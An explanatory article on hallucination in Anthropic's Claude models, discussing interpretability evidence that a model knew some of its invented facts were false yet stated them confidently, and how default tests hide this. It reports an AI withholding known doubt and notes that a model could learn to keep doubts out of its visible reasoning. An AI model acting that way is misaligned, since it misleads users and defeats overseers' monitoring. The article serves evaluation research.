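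These findings don't provide a default rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many training episodes there were, and they came from pre-release versions of the model and from tasks unlike most users' requests. But the pattern also appeared outside training. People who tried the model before its release complained that it made overconfident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft of the assessment against internal records. According to the model's review, the draft understated this problem, and Anthropic revised it.

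Anthropic also examined internal activity with a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. When the model invented facts, some of the descriptions identified them as fabricated. This suggests that the model had information about the falsehood that it did not pass on. This evidence is weaker than the written reasoning because the tool's descriptions can be wrong, the activations came from an early version, and monitors had already flagged most of the transcripts. Reading activations also doesn't establish that the signal affected the answer. To test that, researchers would have to strengthen the signal and see whether the model became more candid.

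A mitigation can therefore fail in at least two ways. The model may have no usable sign that its answer is doubtful, or it may have one and still answer confidently. Both failures look the same in a default test, which marks only the final reply. Better detection of doubt would help with the first, but the second needs training that rewards the model for expressing doubt when it has such a sign. A developer who improved only the detection might see no change in the default hallucination rate.

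Such a gap can easily go unnoticed in standard tests, as Opus 5's results show. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, its accuracy was 11 points higher than Opus 4.8's and its share of wrong answers was 6 points higher, so it must have abstained on about 17 fewer questions in every hundred. These figures don't measure how many of the extra wrong answers the model doubted. On Anthropic's test of overconfidence, which checks whether a model consults the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. It seems to have handled doubt well when it could look something up, but much less well when it had to admit it was guessing.

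A grader with access to the reasoning could separate the two failures by marking whether the model had expressed doubt before each wrong answer. Outside testers often can't do this, because developers tend to hide or summarise the reasoning. The method would stop working if training taught the model to leave its doubts out of the reasoning too.
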